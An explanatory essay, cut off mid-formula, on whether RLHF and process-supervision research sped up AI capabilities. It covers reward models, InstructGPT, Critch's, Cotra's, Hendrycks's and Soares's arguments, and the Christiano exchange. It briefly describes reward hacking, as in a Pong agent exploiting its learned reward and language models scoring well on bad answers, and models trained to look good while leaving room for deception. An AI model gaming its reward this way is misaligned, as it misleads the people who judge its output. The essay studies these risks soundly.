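# Early warnings that research on human feedback and process supervision would speed up AI capabilities

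## Background: the training methods, the idea of a capability externality, and the dates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of that behaviour, a second model learns to imitate their choices, and the system is then trained to score well with that model. Researchers on the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method to modern neural networks in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

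A method that gets a model to do what people want also makes the model easier to sell, and may make it more capable. Between 2017 and 2024, some people concerned with AI safety warned that research on such methods would bring about dangerous systems sooner. Others, including several of the researchers who did this work, replied that the effect was small or welcome. Related work on written critiques and on step-by-step grading of reasoning led to the same dispute.

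### Pretraining, comparisons and reinforcement learning

A large language model is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, it processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

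A language model pretrained to predict web pages may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often list questions together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following instructions helpfully and safely. The researchers addressed this in three steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores new answers. Finally, they trained the language model on a further 31,000 prompts, using only the reward model's scores as feedback.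 This last step saved a lot of human time because it needed no human labelling.

The reward model turns people's choices into numbers. It gives each answer a score r, and its training assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. After each comparison, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. To reduce the total penalty over thousands of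 comparisons, the reward model has to learn what the people who made them tend to like.

The formula comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to compare short video clips. They likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. They also allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten, so the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

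Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable in future. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, ρ the model before this training, π the model during it, and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable, the penalty lowers the model's reward by 2.3β. This keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text that people have judged. The reward model's scores are unreliable on text far from that kind, so the language model can get high scores for bad answers, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure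 in the video game Pong. When they gathered human judgements only at the beginning of training, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly.

### Why safety researchers wanted the method

Learning from comparisons predates Christiano and colleagues, who cite earlier work on it. They describe their contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, that is, to trial-and-error learning with large neural networks. This history matters when judging the counterfactual effect of their research, meaning the difference it made compared with what others would have done without it. Their paper is still the origin of RLHF as laboratories came to practise it.

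OpenAI and DeepMind both presented the project as safety work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gave the same reason for it, the danger of writing a goal by hand and getting it slightly wrong. The main demonstration was a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles and velocities. The robot learned it from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and said the resulting backflip was less elegant.

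Better performance was part of the case for human feedback from the beginning. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agents close to the level of agents trained on the true score. With 1,400 machine-generated comparisons, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. The paper's introduction argues that communicating human objectives to machines would help with misaligned systems, and that handling goals that are hard to specify "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

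All this assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and supported it with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can take enormous effort, while checking a proposed trip is quick. If the assumption holds, people can train systems to do things that people could not do themselves.

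Human feedback fails for some of the tasks that matter most. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Paul Christiano gave the example of an AI system drafting two versions of an infrastructure bill, where a person would find it very hard to tell which was better. Safety researchers had three proposals for such cases. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges the argument. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, each working on a part of it, and the next model learns to match the combined result. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, people train an assistant on simpler tasks and then use it to help them judge harder ones. For example, assistants could help a person judge a novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and following the characters.

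These proposals need the same techniques as RLHF, because each has to train a model from scarce and expensive human judgement. They also need models that can use language. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as a reason for moving from games to text, since an agent that helps a person judge its work has to communicate with that person. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on 5,000 human comparisons, and people then preferred its story continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The safety agenda therefore led researchers from robots to language models, which later became commercially important.

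### Critiques, graded steps, taxes and externalities

A critique is a written description of what is wrong with an answer. Researchers train critique models to write critiques so that a person or another model can judge the answer better.

Process supervision grades each step of a solution, while outcome supervision grades only the final answer and so rewards a flawed argument that reaches the right answer by luck. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of mathematical reasoning, presents process supervision as inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) treats the same experiment as an example of improving an existing model's performance.

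The alignment tax is the performance a developer loses, or the extra cost it bears, by using a safer training method. Ouyang and colleagues used the term when RLHF lowered their model's scores on some question-answering and translation tests. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, added the expense of the alignment work and the delay before release, and argued that companies in a competitive market cannot accept much of any of the three. When the safer method also performs better, the tax is negative, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* claimed for process supervision in mathematics.

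A capability externality is a gain in AI capabilities, or in the speed of AI progress, that comes as a side effect of research done for safety. The term borrows from economics, where an externality is an effect on people who had no part in a transaction. The same measurement can show both a negative alignment tax and a capability externality. If the safer method also produces the stronger model, developers have good reason to adopt it, but people who worry about the pace of AI have a reason to wish it had not been published. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had asked for methods that did not reduce performance, so that nobody would be tempted to build unaligned systems. Much of the later disagreement is about which of these considerations weighs more.

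### What "capabilities" can mean

People on both sides of the dispute have used the word in three senses.

General capabilities are abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction, which raise performance across many tasks. Commercial usefulness is what a model is worth to the people who use it. One can rise while the other falls. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some benchmarks, but people much preferred its answers. Leike's post describes this as a gain in usability that standard benchmarks capture poorly, and explains that pretrained models are hard to handle "because they aren't trying to help you".

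The third sense is the speed of progress across the field, which depends on how much money and talent go into AI and how hard the laboratories compete. A popular product can raise that speed by attracting investors, even if the model behind it has no new abilities. This speed is the hardest of the three to measure because, although testers can compare a model before and after RLHF, nobody can observe how the field would have progressed without the method.

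Critics who say that RLHF advanced capabilities may mean that it attracted investment, while defenders who deny this may mean that it didn't enable the model to solve any new problems. Both can be right. A model's general capabilities most directly affect how dangerous it could be, while its commercial usefulness adds to the danger mainly by speeding up the field.

### The sequence of events

| Date | Event |
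|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues train game-playing and robotic agents on human comparisons |
| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues set out recursive reward modelling |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues apply the method to GPT-2 |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues publish the InstructGPT paper |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | *Let's Verify Step by Step* appears |
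| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model of the same general kind |

OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years after the preference paper, and o1 sixteen months after the process-supervision paper. This sequence doesn't establish how much the papers contributed to those releases.

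A warning counts as a prediction if it was made before the event and specified how safety work would raise capabilities. A general remark that safety research might backfire does not qualify, because it gives no such route. For ChatGPT, a statement that preference learning would turn language models into products people pay for would qualify if made in 2021 but not if made in 2023. Leike's post on alignment taxes cannot have predicted ChatGPT. The post mentions ChatGPT, and LessWrong's *alignment tax* page lists a link to the post from 6 January 2023, so it dates from the first weeks after the release.

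People discounted a route if they considered it and judged its effect small, and they embraced it if they presented the capability gain as a benefit. One person can do both, for example by arguing that RLHF hardly speeds up the field and that more helpful models are good anyway. The test covers what people foresaw and said. Someone may have named the right route in time and still have been wrong about how much the research mattered, if other laboratories would soon have found the same method.

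## Warnings before ChatGPT that preference learning would speed up commercial AI

RLHF could speed up AI by turning language models into products that people pay for. A pretrained model is hard to use, however much it has learned. Feedback training makes it follow instructions, so companies can sell it, and the resulting revenue and investment pay for larger models and more research. The researchers who developed the method carefully measured how hard pretrained models were to use and how much feedback training helped. Their papers did not measure the effect on sales or on later funding, and the people who worried about those effects argued mainly from how technology companies behave.

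### Why a pretrained model was hard to sell

Ouyang and colleagues illustrated the starting problem with examples. They gave GPT-3 a short computer program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options. When they asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT explained the list (not quite correctly) and wrote the story. The researchers chose these prompts to show the contrast, but reported that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time and could do such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully.

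Feedback training was therefore partly a way to draw out abilities the model already had. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described the same gap between what a model could do and what it did by default in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3 had absorbed so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, yet by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra saw this as a small version of the long-term alignment problem, because people will eventually have to supervise systems that know more than they do. A company could also see closing the gap as a way to turn the model into a product it could sell.

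### What the developers measured

OpenAI's early evidence came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models in the style of GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts. Some models only learned to imitate the posters' own summaries. Others went through RLHF as well, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation model ten times its size.

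Part of this advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. When the researchers corrected for length, the preference for these models' summaries fell by about 5%. Even so, people preferred the summaries of a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the posters' own about 65% of the time. Labellers worked for thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to buy an equivalent amount of new human-written summaries for the imitation models. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from learning from comparisons and how much came from paying for more human work.

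Stiennon and colleagues wrote that preference learning could apply to any task where people can compare samples, and listed dialogue as their first example. They also released their dataset of 64,832 comparisons. In discussing broader impacts, they warned that malicious people could use the technique to build persuasive or abusive models, and that it would make large job losses through automation more likely. They did not discuss whether it might speed up AI development itself.

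In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic studied how simple alignment methods behave as models grow. Modest interventions, such as a well-chosen prompt, helped larger models more and carried little or no "alignment tax", or loss of performance, for those models. The researchers also compared ways of learning from human judgement and found that models that learned to rank answers by quality did much better than models that learned to imitate good answers. This advantage often grew with model size, which a developer planning to train larger models could take as a reason to invest in collecting comparisons of answers.

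The InstructGPT paper brought the commercial evidence, because its researchers tested their models on requests from OpenAI's customers. They held back some customers' prompts from training and asked labellers to compare answers to them:

| Model | Compared with | How often labellers preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 of the same size | 85% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 of the same size, with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
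| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | The same model after imitation training only | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | More than half the time |

Worked examples in the prompt closed some of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but most of it remained. If nobody had developed reinforcement learning from human preferences (RLHF), OpenAI could still have hired people to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to copy them. Labellers preferred the RLHF model to a model trained that way about three times in four, so the reinforcement learning added something that the demonstrations had not. The experiment didn't measure how much extra money that difference was worth.

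The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model beat a model with over a hundred times as many parameters on customers' requests because it did what they asked. This does not mean that it knew more. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests, while the classification and question-answering tasks that dominate public benchmarks made up only about 18%.

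The alignment tax appeared on some of those benchmarks: two tests of reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Besides the average reward R, which already includes the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, the training now also maximised

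γ × average of log π(z)

where z is a piece of pretraining text, π(z) the probability that the model gives it, and γ the weight on this term. The model thus kept practising the prediction of web text while it learned to please the reward model. With this change it recovered some of the lost performance on every test and overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on reading comprehension and translation. The researchers also tried to fix the losses with a stronger penalty for drift, which lowered the reward a good deal and never brought full recovery on reading comprehension.

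The repair mattered to them because, as Leike and colleagues had argued in 2018, a high alignment tax tempts people to use unaligned systems. Anyone who accepts that argument is committed to making aligned models as attractive to buyers as possible.

RLHF also took little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640, so the new stage needed under 2% as much. Ouyang and colleagues concluded from this that, for the time being, money put into aligning existing language models would do more than money put into training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. They meant this as good news for alignment, but it was equally useful to a company that wanted to sell language models. Nothing else the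 developers wrote before ChatGPT comes as close to stating the commercial case for RLHF outright. Their discussion of broader impacts covered misuse, high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and who should control access to such models, but not the pace of AI development.

A month later, Anthropic described its own RLHF assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which allowed them to train some models on helpfulness alone. Anthropic's researchers later reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that this training had significantly improved the models' ability to follow instructions. But people found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from the models trained only to be helpful. Ouyang and colleagues had similarly found that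 InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when a user asked for it. A company could therefore use RLHF to make its models more useful without also training them to refuse harmful requests. Companies had some reason to do both because customers dislike offensive products, but that reason covers only the harms that customers notice.

### Critch's warning, November 2020

Written warnings from before ChatGPT are better evidence of foresight than later memories of private ones. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled earlier arguments of this kind, but he wrote that recollection after ChatGPT came out. The warnings people published before its release are fewer and more tentative.

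One warning dates from 19 November 2020, two months after the summarisation paper. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) rated ten fields by how much work in them would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He gave preference learning one out of ten. Only one other field, the study of how systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, scored as low. Interpretability, which tries to make a model's reasoning understandable to people, got eight.

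Critch argued that companies would mostly use preference learning to model consumers just well enough to make products people wanted to use or advertisements they would click on. The research would therefore help companies release usable products faster. He made the same argument about AI alignment as a whole, by which he meant getting one system to do what one person or institution wants. He wrote that progress in alignment "hastens the pace at which high-powered AI systems will be rolled out", and so leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about their use.

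He knew this would be unwelcome on an alignment forum, and he explained in a footnote why he was saying it anyway. He had concluded in 2011, after a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, that deep learning would take off and that the world would therefore need much more alignment work. He now had the same feeling about preference learning and alignment, which he expected to take off in the 2020s and 2030s.

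Critch's prediction holds up fairly well. His examples of preference learning included the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, so he was writing about the method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. He said the research would do harm by speeding up the release of products, and he said roughly when. But he had consumer technology and advertising in mind. He did not mention language models, although GPT-3 had appeared that summer, and he did not describe how successful products would later draw investment into AI.

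Critch's warning is also in tension with his other ratings. He gave preference learning one point out of ten for neglect in 2020 and forecast zero for 2030, because the advertising industry had always needed it. If industry was going to do the work regardless, a safety researcher who joined in would neither add much to the field nor speed it up much. Critch's low score for helpfulness follows from this, but his worry that alignment research shortens the time for treaties is justified only if safety researchers make a real difference to the pace.

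Paul Christiano, who had led the summarisation project, replied to Critch about research on how AI systems handle unfamiliar conditions, which Critch had also criticised for speeding up releases. Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a system once its reliability passes a fixed bar. He thought it more plausible that they add up several qualities and release when the total is high enough.

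An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose research raises a system's reliability from 4 to 6, while its speed improves by one point a year for other reasons. On Christiano's model, the company releases the system once reliability and speed add up to 10, so the research lowers the speed it needs from 6 to 4. It releases two years earlier, but the public gets a system with a reliability of 6 instead of 4. On the model he attributed to Critch, the company requires a reliability of 6 with or without the research. The research lets it release sooner, with the same reliability the system would have had later.

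Critch replied that this was more or less his view. He thought reliability dominated real release decisions so strongly that he treated it as the only factor, and that progress on it "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". He added that he wasn't telling anyone to fear such research for shortening timelines, only that he thought it did little direct good. In both models the research brings the release forward, but the two men disagreed about whether the public gets a safer system in exchange. Neither offered data. ChatGPT doesn't settle the question either, because it was easier to use and less prone to some failures than GPT-3, and OpenAI released it into a market with no fixed standard of reliability.

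Others defended alignment work on different grounds. Nisan, a commenter, pointed out that companies have an incentive to release carelessly aligned systems, and that better techniques would allow governments to demand more of them. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim only if passing a company's internal review and not bringing immediate lawsuits meant that a product could be relied on not to end the world. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that Critch's own goals required something very close to preference learning. Critch wanted technical work that would let companies meet future public demands on AI. Shah wrote that most such demands would be for systems to have some loosely worded property, such as fairness, and that engineers would need a way to turn examples of it into a training signal.

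No one who gave these replies denied that preference learning would bring products out sooner. They accepted this drawback, at least tacitly, because they thought the same research would prevent worse failures.

### Cotra's proposal and its critics, 2021

Four months after Critch's post, Cotra proposed that safety researchers do more work like that of Stiennon and colleagues. They would take an existing large model that had knowledge it wasn't using, choose a task with no simple measure of success, such as giving advice or writing stories, and train the model to do the task as well as it could. She expected most such projects to need RLHF. In her view, a project probably didn't count if researchers hadn't made the model "genuinely useful", and the result should have the potential to become a product after some further design and engineering.

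By early 2021 the worry about commercialisation was familiar enough that Cotra, an advocate of human feedback, raised it herself. The objections she set out to answer included that the work was not neglected, that it looked suspiciously like commercialisation, and that it might cause harm by worsening races between AI developers.

Her proposal excluded making a model larger, and she gave the training of GPT-4, then a hypothetical successor to GPT-3, as an example. Her preferred experiments also had a built-in handicap, which she called sandwiching. In one example, expert software engineers first train a model to write short programs. Researchers then try to reach the same standard using only people who cannot program, with other models to explain the code or help check it. A company that just wanted a good programming assistant would keep the engineers, but the handicap makes the experiment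 resemble the future problem of supervising systems more capable than any person.

These limits distinguish drawing out abilities a model already has from adding new ones. They are less useful for separating safety work from commercial work, because the commercial route depends on drawing out existing abilities. If GPT-3 already knew enough to give good health advice, training it to give that advice would create a valuable product without making the model larger. Revenue from that product could then pay for a larger model.

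One benefit Cotra expected from research on human feedback was practical knowledge of how to select and train labellers, how to word the questions put to them and combine their answers, and what software would make feedback easy to collect. She thought most of this would be developed eventually anyway, but that developing it sooner could be valuable if powerful AI was close. Stiennon and colleagues had already published some of it. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that labellers liked but researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem by giving labellers detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their judgements throughout. Anyone building a commercial assistant could use the same advice.

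A commenter on Cotra's post made a more precise forecast than Critch's. The commenter thought any project that judged its success purely by human feedback would be useless for alignment or worse, because it would train a model to look good to people whether or not it was good. For the same reason, the commenter expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations and possibly attract investors. Cotra instead expected a successful sandwiching experiment to impress machine-learning researchers more than plain human feedback would. The commenter partly agreed, and wrote that "alignment is a bottleneck to value for GPT".

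This forecast meets the test for a prediction better than anything else from the period. The commenter named the kind of model and training, and said that demonstrations could bring in investors. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with plain human feedback, later impressed far more people than any sandwiching experiment did. But the commenter mainly worried that alignment researchers would fool themselves and others with attractive results. The forecast at most implied faster AI progress.

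A LessWrong moderator who selected Cotra's post for the site's recommended writing feared that everything in this area could advance AI capabilities. The moderator worried that researchers might contribute to this inadvertently, and that some would become so good at building useful models that a laboratory would hire them to do it at scale. Cotra's arguments about whether her proposal would increase investment in scaling had not persuaded the moderator, who still recommended the post as one of the less frightening ideas available. Another commenter, from OpenAI, wrote that the proposal resembled what the company was already doing. People had therefore raised the concern about investment with the relevant researchers before InstructGPT existed, and the work continued.

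### Should safety researchers have left RLHF to others?

By 2022 some critics were arguing more bluntly that RLHF taught models shallow preferences for particular tasks, left room for deception and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. In a discussion that year, someone asked Cotra why safety-minded people worked on it. She gave three reasons and noted that many of those people, including Christiano, believed that human feedback alone would probably lead to AI systems taking control from humans.

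Her first reason was that the alternatives were worse. A developer who rewards a model only for things a computer can score, such as winning games or proving theorems, has to hope that it becomes helpful without being trained to, and safety researchers wanted to move the laboratories' culture towards human judgement. Her second was that debate, recursive reward modelling and similar proposals build on human feedback, so nobody could test them until human feedback worked well. Her third was that RLHF gives a realistic baseline, because a cleverer method is only worth having if it works better than RLHF.

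All three reasons concern what RLHF does for alignment, not whether it speeds up AI. The first depends on laboratories adopting the method widely, as does the commercial route to faster AI. But Cotra thought the case for further work had weakened. She guessed that safety researchers should no longer spend much time refining plain human feedback, for instance by making it work with fewer labels, and she mentioned OpenAI's new research on critiques as a better direction.

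In a related exchange, probably from the same year, one participant suggested that large AI companies will use human feedback by default, because they have to get it working before they can release their products. On this view, capabilities researchers should be left to develop it, while safety researchers anticipate how it will fail and work on those failures. The participant presented this as a possible argument but did not endorse it, having not thought enough about the question.

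Like Critch's argument, this one starts from the premise that companies need preference learning for their products, but its complaint is that safety researchers wasted effort. If the companies would have developed RLHF just as quickly alone, safety researchers lost some time on it and did little harm. Their work did the harm Critch feared only if they developed RLHF sooner or better than the companies would have, and the companies then built on the result. The sequence of papers gives some support to this second possibility, since most of the people who developed RLHF for language models at OpenAI were safety researchers, but it doesn't show how long a product team would have needed. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed in 2022 that safety researchers avoid work that raises general capabilities, offered a rule that did not depend on knowing this.

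The respondent accepted the division-of-labour argument as a rule of thumb, with exceptions. RLHF might matter so much for alignment that it deserved attention even in a crowded field. Safety researchers might also try versions that product teams would not, such as the attempts by Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, to get a reward model's error rate extremely low. The respondent recalled that ten years earlier it had seemed hopeless to write human values into a reward function by hand. The respondent counted it as progress that everyone now assumed large companies would train their most advanced systems with something like RLHF, and that safety researchers had apparently helped to bring this about sooner.

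## The proposal to avoid safety research that raises general capabilities

Critch and the commenters on Cotra's post had objected to particular kinds of research. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who was finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside, an undergraduate on leave from Yale, proposed a rule for all AI safety research. Under their rule, safety researchers should look for work that makes models safer without raising their general capabilities, and leave general capabilities to the rest of the machine-learning field. Whether a project meets the rule depends only on how its method affects a model.

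The proposal drew on the older idea of differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and explains it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to apply this idea within AI research and measure the result.

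### How the rule works

Hendrycks and Woodside defined general capabilities with a long list that includes prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning, planning and research, and also helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. They left out specialised abilities such as modelling the climate. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave a shorter definition that is easier to test: accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and making sequences of decisions in typical environments.

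Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to keep these abilities out of safety research because they considered the effect on safety mixed. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause damage by accident, but it is also more dangerous if someone misuses it or if it pursues a harmful goal. They thought safety researchers should aim for work that improves safety more reliably.

Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. Model B scores better than A and has the same general capabilities. Model C scores as well as B but is more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika preferred B, because C's extra intelligence might do harm, and because the rest of the field was already raising capabilities and might have produced C's safety gain anyway.

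They illustrated this with anomaly detection, an image classifier's ability to detect that a picture belongs to none of the categories it has learned. Classifiers that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, also tended to detect anomalies better. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more accurate classifier. But extrapolating the trend to perfect accuracy gave a detection score of only about 88%, where guessing scores 50%. Other methods improved detection without making the classifier more accurate, and the rule favours these methods.

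Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes a proxy for general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. A researcher should at least improve the balance between the two. A more cautious researcher would pursue only methods that left capabilities roughly unchanged. Hendrycks and Woodside did not want methods that lowered capabilities, since developers would be unlikely to use them.

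Some safety researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that there were already plenty of neglected problems to study, and that other people would build the more capable models anyway. They also disagreed with organisations that claim the purest motives and conclude that they must race ahead of everyone else. They doubted that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and thought that more money for safety research might reduce risk further.

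A harder problem for the rule is that companies are more willing to release a system they consider safe, so even safety research with no effect on capabilities could speed up AI. Critch had made nearly the same argument in 2020. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted it but called the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They added that people who worried this much about speed would have to stop discussing catastrophic risks from AI at all, because the discussion also attracts investors. They relied on their own judgement here and gave no estimate of the effect, although they demanded measurement for general capabilities.

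### Preference learning under the rule

Hendrycks and Woodside thought preference learning often fails this standard. People who compare two answers tend to prefer the one from the smarter model, so training on their choices rewards intelligence as well as good behaviour. Companies had collected such comparisons for years to improve translation, advertising and search. As an example of a safety goal that raises capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed recent work that used reinforcement learning on users' preferences for summaries, answers and code.

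InstructGPT is a difficult case for this verdict. Its main achievement was following instructions, which Hendrycks and Woodside list as a general capability, yet it did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. A researcher who applied the two measurements, using benchmark accuracy to measure capabilities, could have judged the method harmless, while one who used the list would have rejected it. If RLHF sped up AI mainly by making models easier to sell, benchmark accuracy was the wrong measure of the harm.

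Hendrycks and Woodside proposed machine ethics, which would teach models about wellbeing, fairness, promises and other things that matter morally, instead of people's preferences about how to do a task. They expected this to improve capabilities less, because a theory of ethics contains little information about how to summarise a document or write a program. But they warned that a model that judges actions by their consequences has to predict those consequences, so a researcher who improved its predictions would be doing capabilities research again.

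They also divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs, a calibrated one has the right degree of confidence in them, and an honest one reports what it believes. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

### Soares's argument from lost time

In 2022, Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, also argued against a common defence of work that advances both alignment and capabilities. Researchers sometimes told him that their work did good overall because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought that most such work did more harm than good, because it used up time that alignment research needed.

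In his simplified model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working at once can do 900 of these in five-year projects. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them, because each step in a problem depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve them. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, too few to solve the four long problems, even if the project completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

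Soares believed that theoretical work was more likely to need long, unbroken stretches of time, while large teams could observe the behaviour of existing models in parallel. He imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher promising that many more people would work on alignment once dangerous systems were close, and replied that more people would not help much with work that had to go through several generations of ideas. The argument depends heavily on this view of alignment, so someone who expects progress to come mainly from experiments on current models can reject his conclusion even if they accept his arithmetic.

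He didn't oppose all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He was more favourable to some theoretical projects, even though they too might shorten the time available. He thought unusual research had a small chance of speeding up AI a great deal, while mainstream research was more likely to speed it up, but only a little, because someone else would probably have had the same idea a few months or years later. He advised researchers doing either kind of work to be careful about what they published.

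One commenter agreed with him for a different reason. The commenter said that most of the ways a piece of research might help alignment lie in the future, so researchers can argue for almost any conclusion about its overall effect and will tend to conclude that their own work is good. Another commenter doubted that alignment research could make up for faster progress, because companies and countries that had an alignment method might not use it. Someone replied that people would have a reason to use aligned AI if it cost no more than the alternative and worked at least slightly better, and suggested that InstructGPT was an encouraging sign. That reply depends on alignment being good for business, which is the effect that had worried Critch.

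### Hendrycks and Christiano on choosing projects

In early 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Hendrycks argued about the rule with Paul Christiano in the comments on an interview transcript. In the interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that progress on capabilities had helped make systems safer, and that progress on safety had helped capabilities. Christiano rejected this as a reason to hurry. He cared about how safe AI systems would be by the time they could do serious harm, and he thought reaching that point sooner would not help.

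But he also thought it would be a bad idea to avoid safety work that makes models more useful. His examples were RLHF and research on robustness, which tries to make systems reliable in difficult or unfamiliar conditions. In his view, researchers who avoided such work would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

Hendrycks answered that many kinds of safety research do not advance general capabilities, and he agreed with Christiano that the underlying aim was a better balance between safety and capabilities. He did not want researchers to choose projects by estimating that balance, because the estimates are uncertain, companies have large incentives to build more capable models, and people under competitive pressure tend to reach the conclusions they want. He therefore proposed that a growing field should aim to affect general capabilities as little as possible,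 and should measure its effect on them.

Christiano wanted to compare costs and benefits directly. He suggested scoring a project like this:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

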